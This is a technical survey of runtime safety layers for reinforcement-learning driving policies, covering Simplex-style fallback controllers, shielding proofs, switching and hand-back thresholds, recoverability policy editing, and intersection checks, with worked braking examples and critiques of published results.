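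The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, from Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The simple controller is highly reliable but performs worse, and the complex one performs well but is less reliable. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois slide deck based on Sha's slides, shows a third part that checks safety and switches between the two.

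A program that sorts a list can run a fast, complicated algorithm, check whether the result is in order, and run a slow, proven algorithm if it is not. Driving is harder because a car cannot undo a bad manoeuvre, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the complex one brings the car into a state from which the simple one would fail.

Engineers could instead build two complex controllers in different ways and hope that they fail at different times. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a presentation of Sha's paper, reports that splitting the effort like this can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core that protects the critical functions matters more.

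### The induction proof

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turns this idea into an algorithm with a proof. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller reaches a safe resting state within N steps, without leaving the safe set on the way. Bastani calls these states recoverable, but in the terms introduced earlier they belong to the fallback controller's feasible set. With f as the model of the vehicle's motion, the rule is

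$$\pi_{\text{shield}}(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{learned}}(s) & \text{if } f\big(s, \pi_{\text{learned}}(s)\big) \in R \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof assumes that the vehicle starts in R, for instance at rest. Suppose it is in R at some step. If the learned policy's action leads to a state in R, the program accepts the action and the vehicle stays in R. Otherwise, the fallback controller moves the vehicle one step along a route that ends safely at rest, so the next state is also in R. Every state in R is safe, and by induction the vehicle never leaves R, however poor the learned policy is.

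The late-braking car from earlier illustrates the switching rule. It approaches a stationary truck at 20 m/s, and its learned policy always holds the current speed. The fallback controller brakes at 8 m/s², and every half second the program chooses between the policy and the fallback controller.

| Speed | Gap now | Gap after holding speed | Distance then needed to stop | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
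| 20 m/s | 40 m | 30 m | 25 m | learned policy |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 20 m | 25 m | fallback |
| 16 m/s | 21 m | 13 m | 16 m | fallback |
| 12 m/s | 14 m | 8 m | 9 m | fallback |
| 8 m/s | 9 m | 5 m | 4 m | learned policy |

At a gap of 30 m, the car can still stop in time, but it could not if it held its speed for another half second. The fallback controller therefore brakes immediately. In the last row, the learned policy regains control while the car is still heading for the truck. This is safe under the rule but causes other problems.

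Bastani builds the fallback from two policies, one that brings the robot to rest and one that keeps it there. Only the second needs a safety proof in advance. The first can be full braking or another learned policy, because the program simulates it before relying on it. A poor stopping policy makes the program reject more of the learned policy's actions but does not invalidate the safety proof. If the simulation runs out of time, the program treats the learned policy's action as unsafe.

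In Bastani's test, a simulated cart had to move right without letting the pole balanced on it tilt more than 0.15 radians, about nine degrees. Without the shield, the learned policy kept the pole within the limit for the 200 steps it had trained for and travelled further than it did with the shield. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the policy visited without the shield were safe, while all the states it visited with the shield were. When the shield lacked the policy that brings the cart to rest, it was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved. The program approximated the cart's motion with polynomials, so the proof does not strictly cover this experiment.

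The rule for switching to the fallback controller needs an accurate model of the car's motion. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s starts braking 30 m from a stationary truck. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² the model assumes, the car needs 33 m to stop and hits the truck at about 6 m/s. If the brakes deliver the full 8 m/s² but respond 0.3 s late, the car travels 6 m before it starts to slow and hits the truck at 4 m/s.

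Other drivers are a bigger obstacle, because the fallback controller has to succeed against every movement that others in traffic might make. This is possible only if there are limits on those movements. Bastani assumes accurate perception and exactly predictable motion, and leaves settings with several moving robots to future work. Stopping in a live traffic lane may also not count as a safe resting state.

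### Planning an escape in every cycle

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff bound the movements of other road users with set-based prediction, which covers every lawful movement. In each planning cycle, an ordinary planner or a learned policy proposes an intended trajectory. The safety layer finds the last moment on that trajectory when the car can still avoid a collision, which Pek and Althoff call the *time to react*. It then plans a *fail-safe trajectory* from that moment to a state that stays safe indefinitely.

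The car may follow the intended trajectory up to that moment only if the layer has found the escape. If the layer finds no new escape in the next cycle, the car keeps to its last verified plan, including the escape at its end. The proof uses the same induction, starting from a standstill.

Because the program computes a new escape for each situation, the escape can be a swerve. The time needed to swerve fully into the next lane is

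$$t_{\text{swerve}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}} + t_r$$

where d is the sideways distance, a the sideways acceleration and t_r the reaction time of the steering. With Pek and Althoff's settings of 3.5 m, 8 m/s² and 0.3 s, this takes about 1.2 s. At 12.5 m/s, the car can start the swerve 15 m from a stationary obstacle. Braking at their limit of 4 m/s² after the same reaction time takes 23 m. The layer tries braking first and swerves only if braking is not enough.

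Fail-safe trajectories were tested in 127 experiments with a BMW. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the BMW weave from side to side while a foam car stood in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s, and the fail-safe trajectory took over after 7 s and stopped it just short of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. It also swerved around a foam pedestrian, with a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s², the highest in any run.

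The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments. Pek and Althoff staged them, so the hazards were not a random sample, and even a random sample of that size with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%. The result is still unusually strong for this field because a real car had to carry out the escape maneuvers.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* reports a similar result for critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner had no information about other road users. TUM's press release on that work, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, says the tests ran in a simulation built from drives in Munich. The software looked three to six seconds ahead.

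### Falling back on a conventional driving policy

Switching to a conventional driving policy is less disruptive than an emergency stop because the policy can continue the trip. *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) pairs a rule-based policy with a learned one. The learned policy acts only when the rule-based policy seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high.

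One way to measure confidence is to train several Q-networks and count how many favour the learned policy. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines it as

$$P_o(s) = P\Big(Q_{\text{learned}}\big(s,\pi_{\text{learned}}(s)\big) \ge Q_{\text{baseline}}\big(s,\pi_{\text{baseline}}(s)\big)\Big)$$

and estimates this probability from the networks. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the learned policy drives if nine of ten networks favour it, and the baseline drives if only six do. Networks tend to disagree where they have little data, so an unfamiliar situation usually returns control to the baseline. But the method can overstate confidence, because training may use a single example many times. Networks that have all fitted the same example can then agree on very little evidence.

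*Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) describes a planner that chooses among several policies with different levels of caution, instead of between two. The planner evaluates each policy with several learned models of traffic and picks the one whose lowest estimate is highest. If a bold policy scores 9, 8 and 2 under three models and a cautious one scores 6, 5 and 5, the planner picks the cautious one because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2.

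The best-known system of this kind is dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning, which Cao, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) present in *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*. It learns from data the car collects while driving, and is meant to ensure that more training never makes the driving worse. The group tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. According to the abstract, it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage. The abstract gives no distance driven, switching rate or crash rate, so it is better evidence that the method can run on a real car than that it drives safely.

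*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a similar test before letting a new policy drive. It uses test data to estimate the new policy's performance, with a high-confidence lower bound. The car adopts the new policy only if this bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. For example, if the current policy scores 0.90 and the new one scores 0.93 with a lower bound of 0.88, the car keeps the current policy. More data might raise the bound to 0.91, and the car would then switch.

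These methods guarantee performance at least as good as the baseline's, which is a weaker guarantee than safety. A baseline that crashes once every 10,000 km is a low standard. The comparison also uses total reward, so extra speed can again offset extra crashes. The induction proof doesn't apply either, because nobody has shown that the baseline can recover from the state in which it takes over.

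The more recent *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a trained policy's own value estimate to choose between that policy and a fallback at each step. Each choice requires one evaluation of the value network and a random number, but no model of the system's motion. The combined controller keeps the fallback's ability to reach a goal and stay there. In four simulated control tasks, none involving driving, it achieved the highest possible rate of reaching the goal. However, it has a similar limit to the previous method because it does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints, so a car could hit something and still reach its destination.

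Malaniya and colleagues also describe methods closer to what a car needs. Recovery RL switches to a recovery policy when a learned safety critic predicts too high a chance of a violation. Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding extends Bastani's approach. When a learned action may be unsafe, a local planner looks for a safe alternative that still makes progress.

### Keeping alternatives from training

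Training normally produces one policy and discards the other solutions found along the way. *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps a second policy as a fallback. In the simulation, a car turns left across oncoming traffic, with all cars starting at 20 m/s. The fastest solution is to accelerate and pass in front of the first oncoming car. A slower solution is to brake and pass between two oncoming cars.

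Two agents train side by side. Both lose 5 points for a collision and 0.1 points per time step. The second also receives a penalty for driving like the first:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = -\frac{1}{M + 0.1}$$

where M measures how much the two agents' speeds differ over a trip. An exact copy would lose 10 points, twice the penalty for a crash, while a clearly different trip with M at 1 loses about 0.9. The weight of this penalty needs care. If it is too small, the second agent copies the first, and if it is too large, the agent ignores the actual task.

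After 300,000 training steps, the fast policy had learned to go ahead of the first oncoming car, and the slow policy had learned to slow down and go behind it. Lecerf and colleagues then enlarged that car's collision radius by 50% to represent uncertainty about its position. The fast policy's performance fell sharply because it now collided with the car, while the slow policy was unaffected. Lecerf and colleagues report no collision rates. The test also favours the slow policy, which serves as the fallback, because the uncertainty affects only the car that the fast policy passes closely. Uncertainty about the second oncoming car could make the slow policy dangerous instead.

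The experiment also leaves out the switch, which Lecerf and colleagues planned to add later with a hierarchical controller. The switch would have to happen early enough, because once the car has accelerated toward the junction, it may be too close to slow down and wait for the next gap. Like any other fallback, a learned alternative therefore needs to be simulated from the next state to check that it still works.

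### Switching too late or too often

A monitor can switch too late if it triggers at a fixed danger threshold without checking whether the fallback controller can still avoid a collision. Suppose it triggers full braking, at 8 m/s², when the time to collision with a stationary object drops to 1.5 s. At 20 m/s, the gap is then 30 m and the car needs 25 m to stop. At 30 m/s, the gap is 45 m but the car needs 56 m, so it hits the object at about 13 m/s. The time to collision needed to stop is v/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. It grows with speed, so a fixed threshold that works in town can be too late on a highway.

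Confidence-based switching can also be late. A learned policy's confidence may be high as the car enters a junction and drop only when a hidden cyclist appears. If the baseline has no good action left by then, its estimated value is also low, and comparing the two policies may leave the learned policy in control.

Pek and Althoff's method switches at the last possible moment to avoid unnecessary interventions. Switching earlier causes more of them but leaves a margin for errors beyond what the calculation already allows for, such as the 0.3 s reaction time. A weaker fallback also has to take over sooner. If it brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it needs 50 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the switch has to happen 25 m earlier.

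They measured the intervention rate on recordings of a person driving a BMW near Munich, treating the driver's current control input as the proposed trajectory. Of the four drives, they analysed the one with the most interventions. The layer found an escape in 6,056 of 6,157 checks and failed in 101, or 1.6%. Pek and Althoff examined each failure by hand, and their percentages correspond to these counts:

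| Cause | Failed checks | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | needless |
| Numerical failure of the optimisation program | 14 | needless |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | needless |

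More than half of the interventions were needless, but the longest of these would have lasted only 1.75 s and slowed the car by about 30%. Most of the needless ones came from missing rules and software errors, which engineers can fix without making the check less cautious. An intervention could be justified even if no crash was imminent, since following too closely usually doesn't end in one.

### Faults that affect both controllers

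A fallback controller protects against mistakes in the learned policy, but not against errors in information that both use. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the learned policy may drive toward her and the monitor will approve the action. The verified stopping trajectory may also run through her position, even if the fallback code has no errors.

Suppose a learned policy makes 100 choices in a million kilometres that would each cause a crash, and the monitor and fallback prevent 99% of the crashes caused by the policy's own mistakes. If all 100 are the policy's own mistakes, one crash remains. If 10 of them come from objects that the sensors missed, the monitor and fallback prevent none of those 10 and 99% of the other 90, so about 11 crashes remain. A perfect fallback controller would reduce this only to 10, so the money is better spent on independent sensors.

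Pek and Althoff assume that the system detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. Their tests did not check this assumption thoroughly, because the car that cut in existed only in the computer's model of the surroundings and no sensor had to detect it.

Lecerf and colleagues' two policies have even more in common. Both receive the position and time to collision of only the three nearest oncoming cars, so neither can react to a fourth. Both were also trained in the same simulator, where oncoming cars never change speed, so their training included no drivers who accelerate to close a gap.

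Physical faults can also affect both controllers. Worn brakes or ice change how the car moves, which makes the monitor's prediction wrong and weakens the fallback manoeuvre that the monitor relies on. A simple fallback controller is easier to verify than a neural network, but its braking still depends on the same tyres.

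## Returning control to the learned policy

A fallback controller can prevent a crash and still return control to the learned policy too soon. In the earlier example with the stationary truck, the learned policy, which always holds its speed, regains control at 8 m/s, 9 m from the truck. Half a second later the gap is 5 m and the fallback controller has to brake again. The car stops 1 m from the truck, but it would have stopped 5 m away if the fallback controller had kept control. The early return has no benefit because the policy still does not slow down.

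The original Simplex design avoided this problem by never handing control back automatically. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the original design's complex controller stays off until someone switches it on again. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also considers only recovery controllers that keep control permanently. A car would be of little use if every needless intervention ended its trip.

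The recovery manoeuvre also affects where the learned policy resumes control. If the fallback controller can only stop, the policy resumes in front of the same obstacle. The local planner mentioned in the previous section can steer around it instead. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes this planner in full. Every state on the route must still allow the emergency stop, and the learned policy's value estimates help rank the routes. On 13 benchmark tasks, the trained system used its shield 76% less often than Bastani's method and earned 29% more reward.

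### Separate thresholds for taking over and handing back

Suppose a fallback controller takes over when the gap to the car ahead falls below 30 m and returns control when the gap exceeds 30 m. The learned policy closes the gap at 1 m/s, and the fallback controller widens it at the same rate. If the system checks the gap ten times a second, control can switch at every check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls this chatter and warns that it can wear actuators, interrupt components and make the ride unpleasant.

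The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, making the condition for returning control to the learned policy stricter than the condition for the fallback controller to take over. If the fallback controller keeps control until the gap reaches 35 m, control switches about every five seconds. The learned policy still closes the gap each time, so hysteresis makes the switching less frequent but does not stop it.

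*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, returns control only when the robot is in a "safer" region, from which no controller's commands could take it out of the safe region within two check intervals. In the truck example, with checks every half second and acceleration of at most 2 m/s², the learned policy would regain control only after the car had stopped 5 m from the truck. A long check interval keeps the cautious controller in charge for longer, while a short one can bring back frequent switching.

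Other designs use time or a safety margin to decide when to return control. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) requires the risk to stay acceptable for a set number of seconds, which also gives the learned controller a better starting state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measures how far the system is from its target state and returns control only when this measure is below a set fraction of the fallback region's limit.

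Phan and colleagues propose a rule that, unlike these, checks what the learned policy will do next. It simulates the policy for a number of steps and hands back control only if the policy would not trigger another takeover. They also retrain the policy while the fallback controller is driving. To test this on a simulated rover, they ran the policy without its safety system from 1,000 starting points. The policy proposed an action that would have triggered a takeover in 100 runs before retraining and 8 after, and it reached the target in 865 runs before and 970 after. The obstacles did not move and were in the same places during training and testing, which made the task much easier than driving in traffic.

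### States from which the learned policy can resume

Guan and Li make the learned policy's feasible set, the states from which it stays safe by itself, the goal of every intervention. The recoverable states mentioned earlier, from which other actions can bring the car back there, form the policy's *recoverable set*:

$$\mathcal{R}_\pi = \{\, s \notin \mathcal{F}_\pi : \text{some actions lead safely from } s \text{ to } \mathcal{F}_\pi \text{ in finite time} \,\}$$

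Phan and colleagues, following Bastani, call a state "recoverable" if the backup controller can keep the system safe from there. Cinun and Hu (2026) use the word the same way in *SAFTER*, where a filter for a four-legged robot tests whether a preset stopping manoeuvre would still avoid every obstacle. A car stopped behind a truck would pass that test even if its learned policy would drive into the truck after regaining control.

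The late-braking policy from earlier waits until the gap is 20 m or less, so a car travelling at 20 m/s with a 40 m gap is outside its feasible set. Half a second of braking at 8 m/s² slows the car to 16 m/s and leaves a gap of 31 m. The policy still can't safely resume, because with decisions every half second it would start braking at 15 m and need 16 m to stop. Another half second of braking slows the car to 12 m/s and leaves a gap of 24 m. From there, the policy would start braking at 18 m and need only 9 m, so it can safely resume, which makes the original state recoverable in two steps.

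To find such states in general, Guan and Li use a *recovery Bellman operator*, a rule for updating a score G for every state:

$$(\mathcal{T}G)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{F}_\pi \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ \beta \max_a G\big(f(s,a)\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, and β is a discount factor. The calculation can start with a score of 1 for every feasible state and 0 for all others. With β at 0.9, the first pass gives 0.9 to every state one step from the feasible set, including the car at 16 m/s and 31 m. The second pass gives 0.81 to states two steps away, including the car at 20 m/s and 40 m. Once repeated passes no longer change the scores, each recoverable state has a score of βⁿ, where n is the fewest steps needed to return. States with no safe way back still have a score of 0. The fastest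 recovery comes from choosing, at each step, the action that leads to the state with the highest score.

A state can score 0 even though the car could stay safe from there. On the simulated highway that Guan and Li used to illustrate feasible sets, the car could stay safe from some on-ramp states under a suitable policy but could not return to the original policy's feasible set.

### A frozen policy with a gated correction

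Guan and Li's method, *Recoverability Policy Editing* (RPE), leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a learned correction:

$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The gate g is either 0 or 1, and the correction δ adjusts the planned trajectory only when g is 1. When g is 0, the car drives exactly as it did before the correction was added. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee this, because changing a network's weights to fix one situation can also change its behaviour in others.

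In traffic, two neural networks estimate feasibility F and recoverability G. To train the F network, Guan and Li run the original policy in simulation. If a run ends without a collision or a departure from the drivable area, they label all its states 1. Otherwise, they assign 0 to every state up to the failure. The G network and the correction learn from attempts to recover, with a reward of 1 when the estimated F rises above 0.9. If that estimate is too high in some state, training counts a failed recovery as a success, and the same error can cause control to return too early on the road.

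The gate opens when F is below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and closes when F exceeds 0.9. While F is between 0.3 and 0.9, the gate keeps its current state. For example, if G stays above 0.1 and F takes the values 0.5, 0.28, 0.6, 0.92 and 0.7 in turn, the gate opens at 0.28 and closes at 0.92. A single threshold at 0.3 would have closed it at 0.6, when the network was still far from confident in the original policy.

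If both estimates are low while the gate is closed, the gate stays closed, and the original policy keeps driving even though the system predicts that it will fail. A separate fallback controller might still stop the car safely or at least reduce the crash speed, so RPE needs one for these cases.

### Three interventions at a red light

One test case comes from nuPlan, a collection of real driving recordings with a simulator for testing driving policies. Guan and Li did not train the correction on it. The ego vehicle approaches a red light at 7.7 m/s, and a vehicle from the side moves toward its path, then stops to let the ego vehicle pass. The original policy keeps slowing for the light. When the side vehicle starts moving again at 11.3 s, the policy brakes harder, but the ego vehicle collides with the side vehicle at 14.1 s.

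With RPE, the gate opens three times, from 9.0 to 9.9 s, from 11.4 to 12.3 s and from 12.9 to 13.2 s. The corrections move the car left, away from the other vehicle, and speed it up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s. Under the original policy, the car was moving at about 5.9 m/s when it crashed. With the corrections, it gets through with 0.53 m to spare. A fallback controller that can only brake could not have avoided the crash this way, but it is unclear from the account of the case whether the car still obeyed the red light.

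Guan and Li tested whether all three interventions mattered by removing one at a time and keeping the timing of the others fixed. The car crashed without either the first or the second, but passed with 0.45 m to spare without the third. In normal operation, the gate might have made up for a missing correction by opening again or staying open longer, so the test shows only that the first two are necessary with this timing.

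The case also shows that the feasibility estimate can be unreliable. The estimate exceeded 0.9 at 9.9 s and the original policy resumed, but the car would have crashed without the second intervention. Either the estimate was wrong or the side vehicle's restart counts as a new disturbance.

### Results on 1,708 scenarios

Guan and Li then tested RPE on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, many of them rare or hazardous. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area. For comparison, they retrained all the weights of the original policy with conventional reinforcement learning on the same unsafe training scenarios.

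| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios kept safe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1,464 of 1,464 | 244 |
| Edited with RPE | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Conventionally retrained | about 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | about 726 |

The headline 48% reduction in safety incidents includes only the scenarios that RPE repaired. RPE also made 13 safe scenarios unsafe, so the total number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, or by 43%, which is still a large improvement. Conventional retraining repaired almost as many scenarios but roughly tripled the total number of unsafe ones. However, it is a weak baseline. Guan and Li mention existing ways to limit how much a model forgets during retraining, such as penalizing departures from the original model, but they compare RPE only with full retraining, not with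 these methods or a simple fallback controller.

The 13 new failures would matter more in ordinary traffic. If RPE continued to repair and introduce failures at the rates seen here, it would cause more failures than it repaired for any policy that fails in fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios. The original policy failed in 14% of this deliberately difficult set. Easier traffic would probably trigger fewer mistaken interventions, so the break-even point could be lower than 1.8%.

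In the originally safe scenarios, the gate opened at least once in 5.8% of cases and was open 1.2% of the time. The mean nuPlan scores for safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance changed by less than half a point. In the originally unsafe scenarios, the gate opened in 83% of cases and was open 39% of the time, so intervention usually took up much more of the drive than it did at the red light.

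With replayed traffic, a result should change only if the gate opens. The gate opened in about 85 safe scenarios, and roughly one in seven of these (13) became unsafe. Of the 127 unsafe scenarios that RPE failed to repair, the gate never opened in about 42. In the other 85 or so, it opened but the correction did not prevent the failure.

### The theorem and the tested system

Guan and Li prove that RPE keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in the feasible or recoverable set. If the car is in the recoverable set, the gate opens and the correction returns the car to the feasible set before it can reach an unsafe state. The original policy then keeps it safe until the next disturbance. The proof assumes that each state and action lead to exactly one next state, and that both sets are known exactly.

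The tested system only estimates these sets, using labels from simulations of limited length. Its failure to repair a scenario does not contradict the theorem, because the car may already have been beyond recovery. The 13 new failures are stronger evidence of errors in the estimates, because the original policy completed those scenarios safely and a perfect gate would not have needed to open over that period. *FAITH* (2026), which also uses a learned safety filter, likewise claims no guarantee for its deployed controller.

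Replayed traffic adds another uncertainty, as it did in the tests of H-CtRL. At the red light, a real driver might have waited instead of following the recorded path. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports that replay produces many collisions when the tested car departs from the recording, and that learned models of other drivers greatly reduce them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds such models to nuPlan, so researchers could repeat Guan and Li's test with traffic that reacts. The measured benefit could rise or fall, because drivers who yield would prevent some of the original policy's 244 failures and some of the edited policy's 140.

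## Failures at intersections

In the red-light case, another vehicle moved into the ego vehicle's path, and braking harder did not prevent the crash. The paths of vehicles at an intersection cross in a *conflict area*. A car is usually safe before or beyond this area, but not inside it. A safety layer that can only slow the car down may therefore stop it inside the conflict area.

### The point of no return

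Suppose the ego vehicle approaches an intersection at 10 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 \text{ m}$$

The conflict area starts 12 m ahead, and the car has to travel 25 m to clear it. This takes 2.5 s at its present speed, but cross traffic arrives in 2 s, when the car would still be inside. Braking after a reaction delay would stop the car 5.5 m inside the conflict area. Accelerating at 4 m/s² after the same delay would clear the area in 2.03 s, just after the cross traffic arrives.

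The check had to act at least 0.55 s earlier, before the car passed its *point of no return*, the last point where it could still brake to a stop at the edge of the conflict area. The car was then 17.5 m from the area and needed 3.05 s to clear it, but the cross traffic was only 2.55 s away, so a check could have rejected the crossing and stopped the car.

A high-level policy that chooses once a second may have to decide even earlier, because the car covers 10 m between choices. Its last useful choice can come 27.5 m before the area. From there the car needs about 4 s to clear the area, so the prediction of cross traffic has to stay accurate for that long. A fallback controller that brakes at 8 m/s² can act later because it needs only 11.25 m, so it could stop the car in the example with 75 cm to spare. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², it would need 15 m and would also be too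 late.

### Misjudged gaps

A gap in oncoming traffic can close sooner than predicted. An oncoming car 50 m from the conflict area, travelling at 10 m/s, arrives in 5 s if it holds its speed but in 3.7 s if it accelerates at 2 m/s². A check on the high-level choice can catch this error while the automated car can still stop before the conflict area, if the check's prediction allows for the acceleration.

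*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) describes an early check of this kind. The simulated car starts from rest at a junction and chooses between waiting and setting off at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². For each acceleration, a program predicts the car's path until the turn is complete and projects every other car forward at constant speed. It gives the other cars a margin that starts at 2 m and grows with time, to allow for some braking and acceleration. If the predicted regions overlap, the mask removes the action. If no acceleration passes, the car waits.

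Isele and colleagues recorded no collisions while training a network on 20,000 simulated trials, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.015% in that traffic. With training, the networks chose better among the gaps that the mask allowed. After about 7,000 trials, a network rewarded for keeping its distance had largely stopped passing within 10 m of other cars. Another network, penalized whenever other cars braked, often pulled out close behind a passing car, which left more room for the next car. A fixed rule with a wider margin did much worse than the networks trained to keep their distance.

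The comparison did not include a learned policy without the mask, so it does not show how many collisions the mask prevented. The team also tried the policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, but reported collision results only for the simulation.

An engineered controller below the learned policy does not necessarily catch a misjudged gap in traffic. *Self-Learned Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections* (Al-Sharman, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) describes a left-turn design from the University of Waterloo in which a learned policy sets a target speed and heading, and model predictive control turns them into a manoeuvre. The design's "feasibility guarantees" cover only whether the car can physically carry out the manoeuvre. Alsharman's doctoral thesis, *Towards Learning Feasible Hierarchical Decision-Making Policies in Urban Autonomous Driving*, assigns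 collision avoidance to the learned level.

*Reinforcement Learning for Intersection Traversal*, a report on Dempster's website, gives the formula for the lower level of a similar system:

$$\min_u \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T} \left( \lVert z_{\text{ref}} - z \rVert_Q^2 + \lVert \dot u \rVert_R^2 \right) dt$$

Here z contains the car's speed, heading and distance from the lane centre, u contains the control commands, and Q and R are weights. The constraints cover the car's motion and the limits of its controls. No other vehicle appears in the problem, so the controller follows the speed set by the learned policy even if it leads to a collision with an oncoming car. H-CtRL's controllers, by contrast, penalized coming too close to other cars.

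The report's test in CARLA used one oncoming car that never yielded, and the policy received that car's exact position and speed. The hierarchy learned the turn with a fraction of the experience that direct control needed, but drove at less than half of direct control's average speed. Each evaluation had only ten episodes, so even a perfect record would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 26%. The reward gave 100 points for finishing and deducted 10 for a collision, so, ignoring per-step terms, an attempt with a 90% chance of crashing still has a positive expected score. The journal article compares the hierarchy with other learned policies, and its abstract gives no collision rates. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a safety check.

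Huang's collision check applies to the subgoals themselves. Once a second, the policy picks one of 12 candidate subgoals up to 20 m ahead. For each one, a network predicts how the ego vehicle and the five nearest cars will move over the next second, and a mask removes the subgoals that lead to a predicted collision. The predictions can differ between subgoals, because an oncoming driver may brake if the ego vehicle pulls out and keep going if it waits. The test covered left turns, right turns and going straight, each with 50 simulated traffic flows.

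| Version | Collided | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full check | 3.3% | 94.7% |
| Without reactions to the subgoal | 4.7% | 91.3% |
| With constant-speed prediction | 8.7% | 88.0% |
| No check | 11.3% | 81.3% |

In a direct comparison with the unprotected hierarchy, the check reduced collisions from 17 to 5 in 150 trips, and more trips reached the goal. The benefit of predicting reactions is much less certain because the only evidence for it is a difference of two collisions.

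Like the other one-second checks, this one can react too late. In the point-of-no-return example, it would let the car continue at 10 m/s until the conflict area was 2 m away. If the prediction then rules out every subgoal, the mask subtracts the same large number from all 12 scores. Under the published formula, this leaves the probabilities the same as they would be without a check.

### Hidden road users

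All of these checks depend on the positions of the other cars. Isele and colleagues assume a view of 100 m in each direction. They estimate that entering the junction from rest takes about 5 s, during which a car at 25 mph covers about 55 m. If a hedge cuts the view to 40 m, a car just out of sight arrives in 3.6 s, and the check may approve the turn. To prevent this, a safety layer has to treat the blind spot as possibly occupied before the ego vehicle enters. Once the other car appears, the low-level controller or the fallback controller can still brake, but this keeps the ego vehicle out of the conflict area only if it still has room to stop.

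Another option is to move so that the sensors can see more. *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) trained policies without a mask and studied whether they could learn to do this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff) reports that the version that could creep forward did best when something blocked the view near the intersection. At walking pace, a car can stop within a metre or two of seeing a hazard.

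*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) adds an estimate of hidden traffic to the safety check. Five neural networks use past observations to estimate where a car and a pedestrian are, and how likely each is to be present. While the ego vehicle waits beside an obstacle, the estimated probability of a hidden car rises, because one may have arrived since the wait began. The system always allows for one more car and one more pedestrian than it has observed.

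The check uses a table that a program calculates in advance. Positions come in steps of 2 m and speeds in steps of 2 m/s, which gives about 23 million states for the ego vehicle, one car and one pedestrian. For each state and acceleration, the program calculates the probability P of reaching the goal safely. The mask allows only actions whose probability exceeds a threshold, and if there are none, the car takes the action with the highest probability. In heavier traffic, the program looks up every combination i of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and takes the lowest result:

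$$P(b,a) = \min_i P(b_i, a)$$

where b stands for the estimated traffic situation. This can overstate safety. If ten cars each pose an independent 1% risk, the formula gives a 99% chance of success, while the chance of avoiding all ten is about 90%. Bouton and colleagues raise the opposite concern about the learned action values, which they combine in the same way and which could make the car too cautious in crowds.

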